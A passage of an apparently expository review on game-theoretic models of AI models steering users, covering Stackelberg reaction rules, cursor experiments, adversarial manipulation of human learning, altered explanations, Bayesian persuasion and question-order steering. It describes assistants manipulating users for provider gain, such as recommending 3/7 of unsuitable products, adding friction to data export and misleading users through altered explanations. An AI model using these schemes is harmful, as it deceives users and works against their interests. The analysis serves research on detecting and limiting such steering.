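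The exit option therefore limits how much the user can lose, without necessarily reducing the machine's payoff by much. It matters most when the leader's aims are far from the user's. A user who could leave with a loss of 0.09 would not accept an outcome with a loss of 0.288. A provider can weaken this protection by making it harder to leave, for example by not letting users take their saved conversations to a competitor.

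As with the threshold for pushing, a machine that is unsure what leaving would cost the user has reason to leave some margin.

### Reaction rules in an assistant

In an assistant, h could stand for how much of a task the user does inside the service, and m for how much effort the assistant puts in. A shopping assistant might compare products more thoroughly the more purchases the user makes through it. The assistant could also respond with friction, such as extra steps for a user who asks to export their data, or with warmth, such as a friendlier tone towards users who share more about themselves. In each case, the leader would set the strength of the response to offset what the user would gain by behaving differently.

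A reaction rule can also serve the user. For example, a tutoring assistant might give fuller hints to students who show more of their own working, which makes asking for the answer straight away less attractive. A student focused on tonight's homework might resent this rule but still learn more from it.

Every useful assistant reacts to its users, and most of these reactions aren't steering. For example, a detailed question usually needs a longer answer than a vague one. Giving longer answers to detailed questions counts as steering only if it passes the four tests, one of which is that the behavior was selected for its effect on users.

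The analogy with the quadratic game is loose. User behaviour is not a single number, and nobody has a formula for a user's costs. In the basic theory, the leader sees everything the follower does, whereas an assistant sees the user's messages but not what the user does on other websites. Zheng and Başar show that an affine rule can still achieve the best outcome available to a leader with partial information, but that outcome is generally worse for the leader than the one it most prefers overall.

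Users also have to know the rule, or at least notice its effects. A user who never discovers that the assistant puts in more effort for loyal customers has no reason to become more loyal. Providers rarely announce such rules, so users would have to learn them from experience, and they can't easily tell whether a poor answer is due to a rule or a difficult question. The steering would therefore probably be weaker than the theory predicts, at least at first.

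*Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (2026) observes that the earlier literature generally ignored the leader's cost of providing incentives. This doesn't matter in the quadratic game, because the machine's cost formula covers all of its objectives. But a provider that rewards users with longer answers has to pay for the computing, so its best target may be less ambitious than if incentives were free.

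Finally, the right slope depends on what the user wants, and users differ. A provider could try to learn this from each user's behaviour, but a user who knows that may behave differently to influence what the provider learns. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a game in which a leader and a follower both contribute to a task, and only the follower knows how large the task is. In one version, a leader that knew the size could use an affine rule to get its favourite outcome, in which each side contributes a quarter of the task. But if the leader overestimated the size by a factor of 8/3, the same rule would produce the follower's favourite outcome, in which the leader does the whole task and the follower does nothing.

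The follower therefore has a reason to distort its behaviour so that the task looks larger. Güçlü and colleagues find that if the follower can distort its behaviour only a little in total, the leader's total loss from not knowing the size need only grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the loss per round becomes negligible. They also find that if the limit on total distortion grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the worst-case loss does too, whatever learning method the leader uses.

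## Laboratory tests of machines that steer people's actions

Chasnov and colleagues designed the quadratic game to test whether people behave as its equilibria predict. They ran three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The numbers below come from their 2023 preprint, and a journal version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

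Participants moved a cursor across a browser window to set h between −1 and 1. A bar on the screen showed their current cost, which they were instructed to keep as small as possible. They could not see the machine's number, m, so they could learn how the machine reacted only by moving the cursor and watching the bar. A session took 10 to 14 minutes, and everyone received $2 however well they did.

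### The faster player follows

In the first experiment, the machine kept moving m towards its best response, which in this game is m = h. Sixty times a second, it closed a fraction α of the gap between m and h. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven values of α from 0 to 1, in random order. At α = 0, m stayed at −0.2, the machine's action in the Nash equilibrium. At α = 0.003, the machine needed about four seconds to close half the gap, and at α = 1 it matched h immediately.

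When the machine stayed at m = −0.2, participants settled near h = −0.2, and these two positions together form the Nash equilibrium. When the machine matched them immediately, they settled near h = 0.2, the best choice for a user who leads. In both cases, the average position did not differ significantly from the predicted one and was far from the other equilibrium. Between these extremes, the faster the machine responded, the closer participants moved to the second outcome.

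If m stays fixed, a person who moves the cursor sees only the direct effect of h on the bar, and so finds the best h for that m. If m follows h instantly, the person sees the combined effect of h and the machine's reaction. To keep the bar small, the person must then find the best point on the line m = h. This is the leader's problem, and participants solved it without seeing m.

The faster player is the follower here, so the person leads when the machine is faster. In theory, the person does much better when leading than in the Nash equilibrium, but the machine does equally well in both cases.

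Chasnov and colleagues point out that the machine's speed would not have mattered if participants had also been making small adjustments based only on the direct effect of h. They reproduced the shift by simulating a person who tries a small movement, waits for the machine to react, and then judges whether the movement helped.

However, a slow machine does not automatically lead. The motionless machine got only the Nash outcome because its action was fixed at −0.2 instead of −0.08, the best action for it to commit to.

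### An accurate model of the person can backfire

In the second experiment, the machine followed a reaction rule, m = Lh, and tried to improve the slope L, which started at 1. Trials came in pairs, and in one trial of each pair the machine added a constant to m. It compared the participant's typical behaviour in the two trials to estimate how much h changes when m changes. It then adopted the rule that would be best if the participant kept reacting in that way, and repeated the process over ten pairs.

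In theory, a participant facing L = 1 lowers h by 0.2 for each increase of 1 in m. The machine's best rule against that reaction has a slope of about 1.17. But the participant reacts more strongly to the steeper rule, so the next slope is about 1.26, and the process settles at about 1.35. There, each side correctly anticipates the other's reaction and has the best rule for it, which economists call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. In this game, h is 0.276 and m is 0.373 at that equilibrium.

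Putting these values into the two cost formulas shows that the machine has raised its own cost from 0.020 to 0.043 and lowered the person's from 0.080 to 0.060. Participants' behaviour moved in the predicted direction, with final slopes close to the theoretical ones and final positions between the starting equilibrium and the predicted one.

The machine's error was to treat participants' reactions as fixed, when they depended on its own rule. Its estimates of those reactions did not differ significantly from the theoretical ones. A provider that optimises its assistant against an accurate model of how users behave today could make the same error and end up worse off once users adjust.

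### Steering without knowing what the person wants

In the third experiment, the machine used only its own cost and did not estimate the participant's reaction. It used m = Lh in one trial and a slightly different slope in the other, then compared its typical costs. It lowered L in proportion to the difference if the steeper slope had the higher cost, and raised L if the steeper slope had the lower cost.

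Suppose the two slopes are 1 and 1.1, with the same gap of 0.1 that Chasnov and colleagues used in their simulations. If the participant responds optimally, the machine's cost is 0.0200 with the first slope and 0.0262 with the second, so it rises by about 0.062 per unit of slope. The machine doubles this number and subtracts the result from L, so its next slope is about 0.88. The table shows the results of further steps, calculated from the cost formulas for a participant who always responds optimally.

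| Slope L | h | m | Machine's cost | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.0200 | 0.080 |
| 0.8 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 0.0091 | 0.089 |
| 0.6 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.0018 | 0.095 |
| 5/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 0 | −0.133 | 0 | 0.0178 | 0.087 |

The earlier derivation of the slope of 5/11 used the user's marginal costs, but this procedure finds the slope without them. Participants take their own costs into account when they choose h, and h affects the machine's cost, so the machine only has to measure the result. It does need its own target, because every rule it tries is a straight line through that target.

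The machine also works at two speeds. Within a trial, it reacts instantly, like the fastest machine in the first experiment. It changes its rule only between trials, based on how the participant behaved over a whole trial under each rule, and this slower process makes it the leader.

The machine settles on a slope of 5/11, which is the worst rule in this family for the person. Every rule is a line through h = 0 and m = 0, so the person can always choose h = 0 and get a cost of 0.096. Some other choice of h gives a lower cost at every slope except 5/11.

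Over the ten pairs of trials, participants moved from near h = 0.2 to near 0, and the machine's cost fell sharply. Chasnov and colleagues report that its final cost did not differ significantly from the optimum of zero (P = 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). That test is not very informative, because the cost can never be negative, so the average must be above zero unless every participant ended exactly on target. The slopes were still a little too steep, and differed significantly from 5/11. This added little to the machine's cost, which is very flat near the optimum. Even a slope of 0.6 removes about 90 per cent of the initial cost.

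The sample may also have been smaller than stated. The supplement lists 19 degrees of freedom for every test, which implies 20 people, but the test statistics and effect sizes for the third experiment are consistent with about ten observations. The fall in the machine's cost is large enough to be convincing even with ten people, but the exact end point is less certain.

Participants probably had little chance of noticing that they were losing anything. The bar's height was the square root of the cost, to make small differences easier to see. Even so, a rise in cost from 0.080 to 0.096 makes the bar only about 10 per cent taller, and the change took place over ten pairs of trials. The screen did not show how small the bar could have been under another rule.

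### Other starting points, targets and costs

Chasnov and colleagues also ran a variant with 20 people in which the machine began with L = 0, so that m was 0 whatever the participant did. The best response to that is h = −0.133, on the other side of the target. From the fifth round onwards, the machine's optimum again fell within the middle half of participants' positions. A general drift to the left or right is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result does not rule out a drift towards the centre of the screen out of boredom or practice.

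A variant with 18 people addresses that possibility by moving the target. The machine aimed for each combination of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for h and for m, and in the last three rounds the middle half of positions included its target. According to the cost formula, the person's cost at these targets ranges from 0.064 to 0.149. The best target leaves the person better off than leading would, and the worst leaves them slightly worse off than the Nash equilibrium. All the targets are close to the original one, so nobody has shown that the method can hold people at an outcome that is very bad for them.

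Chasnov and colleagues repeated all three experiments, again with 20 people in each, using a Cobb-Douglas cost function, a form from economics that multiplies quantities raised to fixed powers. The person's cost was 1 − 2(1 − h)^0.175 × (h + 1.1m)^0.5, with h limited to values between 0.2 and 0.8. The outcomes shifted in the same way as before. In the third experiment, the machine's target was now h = 0.5 and m = 0.5, and participants moved towards it. The method therefore doesn't depend on quadratic costs, although this cost function, like the quadratic one, has no sudden jumps.

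### A display that points the wrong way

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the first experiment to games in which a player could control two numbers at once. Participants tried to keep a circle small. The study tested five adaptation rates for the machine (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1), with 30 people in each version of the game. As before, outcomes were near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly, and the person led when it adapted quickly.

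The machine's cost was lowest, close to zero, at the middle adaptation rate of 0.01. The outcome that minimised its cost lay about halfway between the two equilibria, and people ended up about there at that rate. A designer could therefore steer people to an outcome between the two equilibria just by choosing how quickly the machine adapts.

Isa and colleagues then gave another 30 people more information. These participants saw a seven-by-seven grid of dots around the cursor instead of a circle, and each dot was shaded to show what their cost would be at that position. This moved them towards the Nash equilibrium, the worse of the two equilibria for them. Their costs also no longer fell steadily as the machine became faster, and were higher at the middle rate.

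This is probably because the grid showed how good each position would be if m stayed where it was, which is wrong when the machine reacts. Following the lighter dots means best-responding to the machine's current action, and this leads to the Nash equilibrium. A person who sees only the circle has to try things out, and so learns how the machine reacts.

Part of the effect may have come from the speed of the machine and not the display. Isa and colleagues took 60 samples a second with the circle but only 24 with the grid. If the machine updated m once per sample, as their algorithm suggests, it reacted two and a half times more slowly to the people who saw the grid. At α = 0.001, it would have needed 29 seconds to close half of a gap, in trials that lasted 25 seconds. Slower machines produce outcomes closer to the Nash equilibrium anyway.

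### Exploiting how people learn

The machines described so far relied on people to find their best response. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead exploited the regular patterns in how people learn and make mistakes. They trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, on records of people doing a simple task until it could predict their choices. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated person, and tested the adversary on real people in three tasks.

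In the choice task, people picked one of two squares 100 times, and some picks earned a reward. Before each pick, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, aiming to make people favour one target square. It had to assign 25 rewards to each square in total, so it couldn't simply assign more to the target. But people never saw the rewards on a square they didn't pick, so the adversary could assign the other square's rewards when the model predicted that people wouldn't pick it. People picked the target about 70 per cent of the time.

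The second task tested whether people could hold back a response. They had to press a key for one symbol and do nothing for another. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and the orders it chose produced nearly a quarter more errors than a random order.

The third was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the person received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible for itself and another to make the two sides' earnings equal. Both succeeded, so the same method can be used for selfish or fair aims.

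The influence in the choice task differs from a Stackelberg leader's. The two squares offered the same number of rewards in total, so anyone who knew the full schedule would have had no general reason to favour the target. People who favoured it drew a sensible conclusion from a misleading sample. They resemble users who trust an assistant because they can't see its hidden prompt.

*Attractor Inversion* (2026) studies how such adversaries work in a two-option choice task and a press-or-hold-back task. It replaces the large neural network with one that is small enough to analyse, with only four internal units. The analysis suggests that the adversary's reward schedule changes the point towards which people's choices drift when no reward arrives, rather than pushing people one choice at a time. The paper also proposes a way to detect from the outside that a reward schedule is steering people,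 which could be useful for auditing services that allocate rewards in ways their users can't see.

Li and Yin applied a similar method to a system closer to an AI assistant in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024). People made decisions with the help of an AI recommendation and an explanation of which features of the case had mattered most. Li and Yin trained a model to predict people's decisions from the recommendation and explanation, then altered the explanation until the model predicted the decision they wanted. The altered explanations moved people's real decisions towards that target, whether the aim was to help or mislead them, and people often didn't notice anything wrong.

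### From a cursor to an assistant

In the experiments by Chasnov and by Isa, the researchers chose the participants' costs and displayed them on the screen. The results show that people can minimize a quantity they can see, even when a hidden machine is changing it. They don't show that people have stable aims of their own that a machine could exploit in the same way. A user who asks for advice on a career or a purchase has no such display, and may not know for months whether the advice was good.

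The trials also gave people far more feedback about how the machine reacts than users of an assistant get. A 20-second trial contained 1,200 updates, all about a single number, while somebody might use an assistant only a few times a day, with a different request each time. Users therefore probably take longer to settle on a best response, and a machine that compares its results before they have settled may adjust its rule in the wrong direction. The tasks were small, too. Isa and colleagues found the same effect of speed with 64 numbers for the person and 128 for the machine, but only with simulated people.

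Participants couldn't switch to a competing machine and had no money at stake. They also didn't try to outwit the machine, as far as Chasnov and colleagues could tell. A user with more to lose might distort their behaviour so that low slopes appear to give the machine worse results.

None of the cursor experiments involved language. An assistant can give reasons, make promises and flatter, and a user can ask it questions or tell it to stop. Language could make steering easier or harder, and experiments with chatbots are a better way to find out which. The small samples are a less serious weakness, at least for the direction of the effects, because the shifts between equilibria in the main experiments were large compared with the differences between participants.

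The procedure in the third experiment seems the most likely to carry over to AI assistants. It needs something to vary, a measure of the machine's own success, and people who adjust to each version. Companies that compare two versions of a product on different groups of users have all three. If a provider kept whichever version of its assistant led to more purchases, it could arrive at a rule that steers users without modelling what they want. Its advantage over the laboratory machine would be that averaging over thousands of users reveals differences too small to see in one person. But the laboratory machine took ten pairs of trials to adjust a single number. An assistant's behaviour has many aspects, and a provider that varied them one at a time would need a separate comparison for each.

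## Committing to what the user is told

The machines in the cursor experiments steered people by changing the penalty for each position. An assistant can rarely do this, because it doesn't set the price of a laptop or the side effects of a drug, but it can change what the user believes about them. Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence behaviour: changing people's incentives, making an outcome easier to achieve, and providing information. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that information alone can steer even someone who knows it was designed to influence them.

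The model is a Stackelberg game in which the leader commits to a persuasion scheme instead of an action. The scheme gives the probability of each message in each state of the world, for example when a product suits the user and when it doesn't. The user knows the scheme, sees the message, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the action that looks best.

### The purchase example

A product has a 30 per cent chance of suiting the user. Buying it gives the user 1 if it suits them and −1 if it doesn't, and not buying gives 0. The assistant can tell whether the product is suitable, and it gets 1 if the user buys. Without advice, the user would average −0.4 from buying, so they don't buy.

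An honest assistant recommends the product only when it is suitable. It makes a sale 30 per cent of the time, and the user's average gain is 0.3. Suppose instead that the assistant recommends every suitable product and a share q of the unsuitable ones. The user will follow a recommendation if it is at least as likely to be right as wrong, which requires 0.7q to be at most 0.3, so q can be at most 3/7.

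| Share of unsuitable products recommended (q) | How often the assistant recommends | Chance that a recommended product suits | Sales | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 68% | 44% | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 52% | 58% | 0.02 |
| 3/7 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 46% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 0% | 0 |

At q = 3/7, the assistant sells twice as often as an honest one, and the user's gain falls from 0.3 to 0. The user knows that half of all recommendations are wrong and makes no mistake by buying, since at even odds buying is as good as not buying. The model breaks this tie in the leader's favour, as in the recommendation game, but sales are still 59.4 per cent at q = 0.42, where the user strictly prefers to buy.

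Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers for a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge. The judge convicts 60 per cent of all defendants, despite knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty.

The scheme can't leave the user worse off than they would be without an assistant, because they could always ignore it. But it can cancel out improvements meant to help them. Suppose a returns policy halves the loss from an unsuitable product to 0.5. The user will now buy if the chance of a good match is at least one in three, so the assistant can raise q to 6/7 and sell 90 per cent of the time. The user's average gain is still 0, while honest advice would still give them 0.3.

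### The general method

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems by looking at the beliefs a scheme produces instead of its messages. A rational user's beliefs after the message must average out to their belief before it. If the user starts at 30 per cent, a scheme that sometimes raises this belief must at other times lower it. Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so the assistant can produce any set of beliefs that averages to the user's starting belief.

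A graph can show the assistant's payoff on the vertical axis against the user's belief that the product suits them on the horizontal axis. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5, where the user doesn't buy, and 1 from there upwards. A scheme that splits the user's belief between two points on this graph has an expected payoff equal to the height of the straight line joining them, measured at the starting belief. The best expected payoff the assistant can get is the height, at the same belief, of the concave envelope, which is the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. The envelope looks like a string stretched tightly over the graph.

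In the purchase example, the string rises in a straight line from a payoff of 0 at belief 0 to a payoff of 1 at belief 0.5, then stays flat. At 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is the 60 per cent sales rate. The ends of the sloping part are the beliefs to produce. The user should end up certain that the product is unsuitable 40 per cent of the time and at even odds the other 60 per cent, which averages to 0.3. Half of the recommendations, or 30 per cent of all cases, are therefore for unsuitable products. Since the product is unsuitable in 70 per cent of cases, the assistant recommends 3/7 of unsuitable products.

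The envelope also shows when persuasion doesn't help the assistant. A user who already puts the chance at 60 per cent will buy without any advice, so the assistant does best to reveal nothing. Persuasion helps in the example because the user's decision changes at a threshold. If the user instead spent an amount proportional to their belief, the graph would be a straight line and every scheme would give the assistant the same expected payoff.

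### What the scheme depends on

The theoretical limit holds only if users know the scheme, and few users of real assistants know anything so precise. As with a hidden system prompt, the limit doesn't apply to users with mistaken beliefs. If all users thought the assistant was honest, it could recommend the product every time and sell to everyone, and users would lose 0.4 on average. If sales exceeded 60 per cent, more than half of purchases would be unsuitable, which would be evidence that users had misjudged the assistant.

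The assistant also has to keep to the scheme, even when it would gain by recommending a product it should reject under the scheme. Without any commitment, the exchange is what economists call cheap talk, in which the sender can send any message without penalty, whatever it knows. In the purchase example, if one message made a sale more likely than another, the assistant would always send it, so the message would carry no information. The user's belief would stay at 30 per cent, and the user would not buy. The user's average gain would be 0, as it is under the 3/7 scheme, so committing to that scheme benefits only the assistant, while committing to honesty benefits both sides.

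In some intermediate cases, the sender can withhold results but can't falsify them. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is then the same as under full commitment, as long as the receiver knows what test the sender ran, because the receiver can treat silence as bad news. This no longer holds if the sender can run more tests in secret. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one test but can then privately run others and report only the results it likes. The sender can't get its full commitment payoff in any equilibrium if the receiver is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender can run, and selective reporting could benefit the sender after its best test. An assistant that can run dozens of searches before it answers is in a similar position. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) is more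 favourable to the sender. In its model, the sender chooses what to disclose, but the receiver allows for that choice and can end up with the same beliefs as under full commitment.

Users may also have other sources. Suppose an independent review exposes half of all unsuitable products and never criticises a suitable one. The assistant can offset this by recommending 6/7 of the unsuitable products instead of 3/7. The review exposes half of these, so sales stay at 60 per cent and the user's gain stays at 0. The review helps the user only if it exposes more than 4/7 of unsuitable products, because the user would then buy an uncriticised product even without the assistant. If it exposes 80 per cent, the user gains 0.16. In this example, whatever share the review exposes, the user gains only what the review alone would have given them.

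### Steering through questions

Assistants also ask questions, such as whether the user wants a casual dinner or fine dining. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, model each question as a partition of the options into groups, from which the user picks one. At the start the user knows nothing about the individual options, but they can tell how good each group is on average, and they choose the one with the highest average. The assistant then divides that group, and the process repeats until one option is left.

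Here is a small example in the spirit of their proofs. A user would value a Thai restaurant at 1, an Italian one at 0.4, and two others at 0. The assistant earns most from the Italian restaurant and asks, "Would you like the Italian place, or something else?" The other three average 0.33, so the user takes the Italian. If the assistant had first offered one of the two restaurants valued at 0, the user would have turned it down, and the two left besides the Italian would have averaged 0.5. The user would then have said no to the Italian place when asked the same question, and ended up at the Thai restaurant.

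No sequence of questions can lead the user to an option worth less than the average of all the options, which is 0.35 here, because each group the user picks is at least as good on average as the group it came from. Given the averages they saw, the user also never wishes they had answered an earlier question differently. A user who ends up at the Italian restaurant has no sign that anything went wrong, even though it is worth 0.6 less to them than the Thai one.

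Banchio and colleagues compare an assistant that doesn't know the user's tastes with one that does and can always steer the user to the most profitable reachable option. An uninformed assistant that offers options in a fixed order may earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the informed assistant's profit. One that randomises the order in the best way is sure to average more than 1/(n − 1) of that profit, where n is the number of options, so more than a third with four restaurants. It only needs to ask questions of the form "this one, or something else?" An assistant that remembers a user's past choices could presumably get closer to the informed assistant's profit.

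If the user might leave, the best policy is sometimes to show a longer list, so that whatever the user wants has some chance of being named. If the assistant can hide options that the user doesn't know about, and the user has nowhere else to go, it doesn't need to ask any questions and shows its favourite.

The user in this model is less sophisticated than the one in the purchase example. They take each question at face value and never wonder why the Italian place came up first. A user who wondered could ask for the full list, which would end this kind of steering. Banchio and colleagues describe the model as a theoretical exercise.

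### Several assistants

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when a user who can consult several competing assistants with different biases is served as well as by a single assistant that shares the user's aims. In their model, each provider commits to a conversation rule, which says how its assistant will continue any conversation. All providers commit at once, and the user sees the rules before deciding how to use the assistants. This is a Stackelberg game in which the providers are the leaders and are in a Nash equilibrium with one another.

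The main condition is approximate market alignment. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the state of the world is y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the payoffs of the k providers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, a constant c and an error ε such that, for every action and every state,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

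Some weighted average of the providers' aims, plus a constant, matches the user's aims to within ε. No single provider's aims have to be close to the user's.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults assistants sponsored by drug companies. Each assistant's payoff is higher when the patient recovers and when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Suppose the doctor must prescribe one of two drugs, and each assistant gets a bonus of 0.2 when the doctor chooses its sponsor's. The average of the two payoffs is then the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so setting c = −0.1 makes the match exact. If there is a third drug whose maker has no assistant, the average includes the extra 0.1 only for the first two, and the smallest possible ε is 0.05.

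The guarantee holds because, in equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned assistant would use. Suppose the outcome of such a switch would be the same whichever provider made it. Then the weighted average of the providers' payoffs wouldn't rise either. That average tracks the user's payoff to within ε both before and after the switch, so the switch could raise the user's payoff by at most 2ε. The user's payoff is therefore already within 2ε of what an aligned assistant would provide, or within 0.1 in the example with three drugs.

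Collina and colleagues complete the argument by showing, in three settings, that it doesn't matter which provider switches. In one, the user talks to every assistant and responds optimally. The 2ε guarantee then holds in every equilibrium if an aligned assistant could lead the user to the best action given everything that both of them know. The user would take that action no matter which assistant pointed it out.

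Another setting has a user who is honest but imprecise. In each round they report how good they currently think each action is, and at the end they choose by logit response, which makes better actions more likely but not certain. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to λ times its expected payoff, so a higher λ means a more reliable user. This imprecision reduces the user's expected payoff by at most the natural logarithm of the number of actions divided by λ, which is about 0.046 for ten actions and λ = 50. The user's total shortfall from a fully informed choice is at most this amount, plus 2ε, plus an error that shrinks as conversations get longer. This bound also requires the user's and the assistants' information to be substitutes, meaning each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

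That last error makes the guarantee weak in practice. Putting numbers into the formula shows that even with two actions and perfect market alignment, the bound rules nothing out unless the conversation lasts more than a million billion rounds. Real conversations may converge far faster, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

In the most practical setting, the user tries all the assistants and then uses only the best one, as a company might after a trial period. The 2ε guarantee then holds without any assumption about what each party knows. If the user were getting less than an aligned assistant would provide, any provider could win the user by switching to the aligned rule, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched.

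### When competition does not protect the user

Having several biased assistants does not guarantee that the user benefits if their designers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, when two in three defendants are guilty. One assistant favours conviction, the other favours acquittal, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. Each designer chooses the scheme that would be best if its assistant were the judge's only adviser. The prosecution's assistant reveals nothing, because the judge convicts by default. The defence's assistant reports every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is just accurate enough for the judge to acquit everyone it reports as innocent. The judge averages 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. Convicting everyone without advice would give the same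 5/3, so the two assistants together do not help the judge. A prosecution that anticipated the defence's scheme would have had a reason to expose the guilty defendants whom the defence's assistant reported as innocent.

Biases that all point the same way are a more serious problem. Suppose two assistants in the purchase example both profit from every sale, whichever one the user consults, perhaps because the product's maker sponsors both. No weighted average of their payoffs depends on whether the product suits the user, so market alignment fails badly. If both use the 3/7 scheme, neither gains by becoming more honest, and the user's gain stays at 0. If instead only the assistant the user picks earns a commission, each can win the user by recommending slightly fewer unsuitable products than the other, until both are honest. Market alignment fails here too, so it is sufficient but not necessary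 to protect the user. The outcome in this example depends on whether a provider profits from winning users away from its rival.

To test whether market alignment is plausible, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate films under 100 rephrasings of one prompt. The best weighted average of these raters predicted the average human rating with a mean squared error about 71 per cent lower than that of the best single rater. In a similar test on moral judgements the reduction was about 52 per cent, though that test used another prompt to a language model in place of the human. Mixtures of nine models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys better than the best single model did. These results are encouraging, but they measure average error, whereas the market alignment assumption limits the error for every action in every state. Averaging also tends to cancel the scattered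 errors that come from rephrasing a prompt, but it would not remove a bias caused by a commercial interest that all providers share.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small markets of up to six assistants. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and adding a second assistant often brought a large improvement. They acknowledge that the theory assumes both that providers reach an equilibrium, which may be very hard to compute, and that the user draws correct conclusions from what the assistants tell them. The theory also assumes that all users have the same aims. They expect the commitment assumption to become less realistic as assistants retain more from one session to the next, which would bring the situation closer to cheap talk.

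### When providers become the players

In the models so far, a user's decision affects only that user and the providers. But users also deal with one another, for example when a buyer and a seller both ask an assistant for advice on their negotiation. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies large populations of people who meet at random to play a game, each following one provider's instructions. The providers choose the strategies, and each tries to maximize its own clients' total payoff.

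If every provider advises people in only one role, such as only buyers, the outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. New outcomes become possible when a provider advises both sides. Shaki and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors get −4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so players who choose for themselves all defect and get −4.

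Now suppose one provider advises 90 per cent of people in each role and another advises the remaining 10 per cent. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them all to cooperate, and they average −2.3. The small provider's clients also mostly meet cooperators, so it tells them to defect, and they average −0.4. Everyone does better than they would without the providers, but the small provider's clients do best.

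A client of the large provider who secretly defected would also average −0.4. The provider's advice therefore benefits its clients as a group but goes against each client's individual interest. A provider's aim can differ from a user's even when the provider cares only about its users. The model avoids this conflict by assuming that clients always follow instructions and never switch providers.

Whether a larger share of users helps a provider depends on the game. In a game that rewards players for siding with the majority, the larger of two providers does better, and in another of Shaki and colleagues' examples a medium-sized provider does best. When the same game is repeated, patient providers can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. They do this by threatening to punish whoever deviates. Providers see only what people did, not who advised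 them, so they take turns making occasional secret test moves that help reveal who deviated. Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future and don't claim that current assistants behave this way.

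## Users whose responses are noisy, abrupt or non-linear

Most of the models so far assume that the user always takes the best available action, however small its advantage. The leader's best commitment then tends to leave the user almost indifferent. Real people don't reliably notice such small advantages, and they misjudge odds. Even a perfectly rational user may respond to a stronger incentive by doing less. Some of these departures weaken steering, and others give the leader new ways to steer.

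### Noisy choices

The usual model of noise is logit response, which Collina and colleagues used for their imprecise user. If two actions' payoffs differ by d, the user takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λd)). At λ = 0 the user is equally likely to take either action, and as λ grows their behaviour approaches a best response. A user with λ = 5 takes an action that is better by 1 about 99 per cent of the time, but an action that is better by 0.1 only 62 per cent of the time. The value of λ depends on the units of payoff, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

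The same formula also describes a population of perfectly rational users whose payoffs differ in ways the provider cannot see, so the randomness need not come from mistakes.

In the recommendation game, a user's payoff from relying exceeds the payoff from checking by 1 − 2p, so a user with λ = 5 relies with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5(1 − 2p))). The assistant gets 1 + p plus twice that probability. The textbook commitment of p = 1/2 gives it 2.50 instead of 3.50, because half of these indifferent users check. Always advising evenly (p = 0) gives it 2.99. The best commitment is to push about 21 per cent of the time, which gives it 3.11 because 95 per cent of users still rely. Pushing one percentage point more often than this would add 0.01 directly but lose 0.01 because fewer users would rely.

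An assistant that pushes 49 per cent of the time earns 3.49 from a perfect responder but only 2.54 from a user with λ = 5, because relying on the assistant gives the user an advantage of just 0.02, which is too small to affect this user much. To keep 95 per cent of users relying on it, the assistant must give them an advantage of about 2.9/λ, which is 0.59 at λ = 5.

The table gives the assistant's best commitment for several values of λ.

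| λ | Best share of pushed answers | Assistant's payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.77 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 3.11 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.27 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 3.44 | 0.55 |
| Perfect responder | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 |

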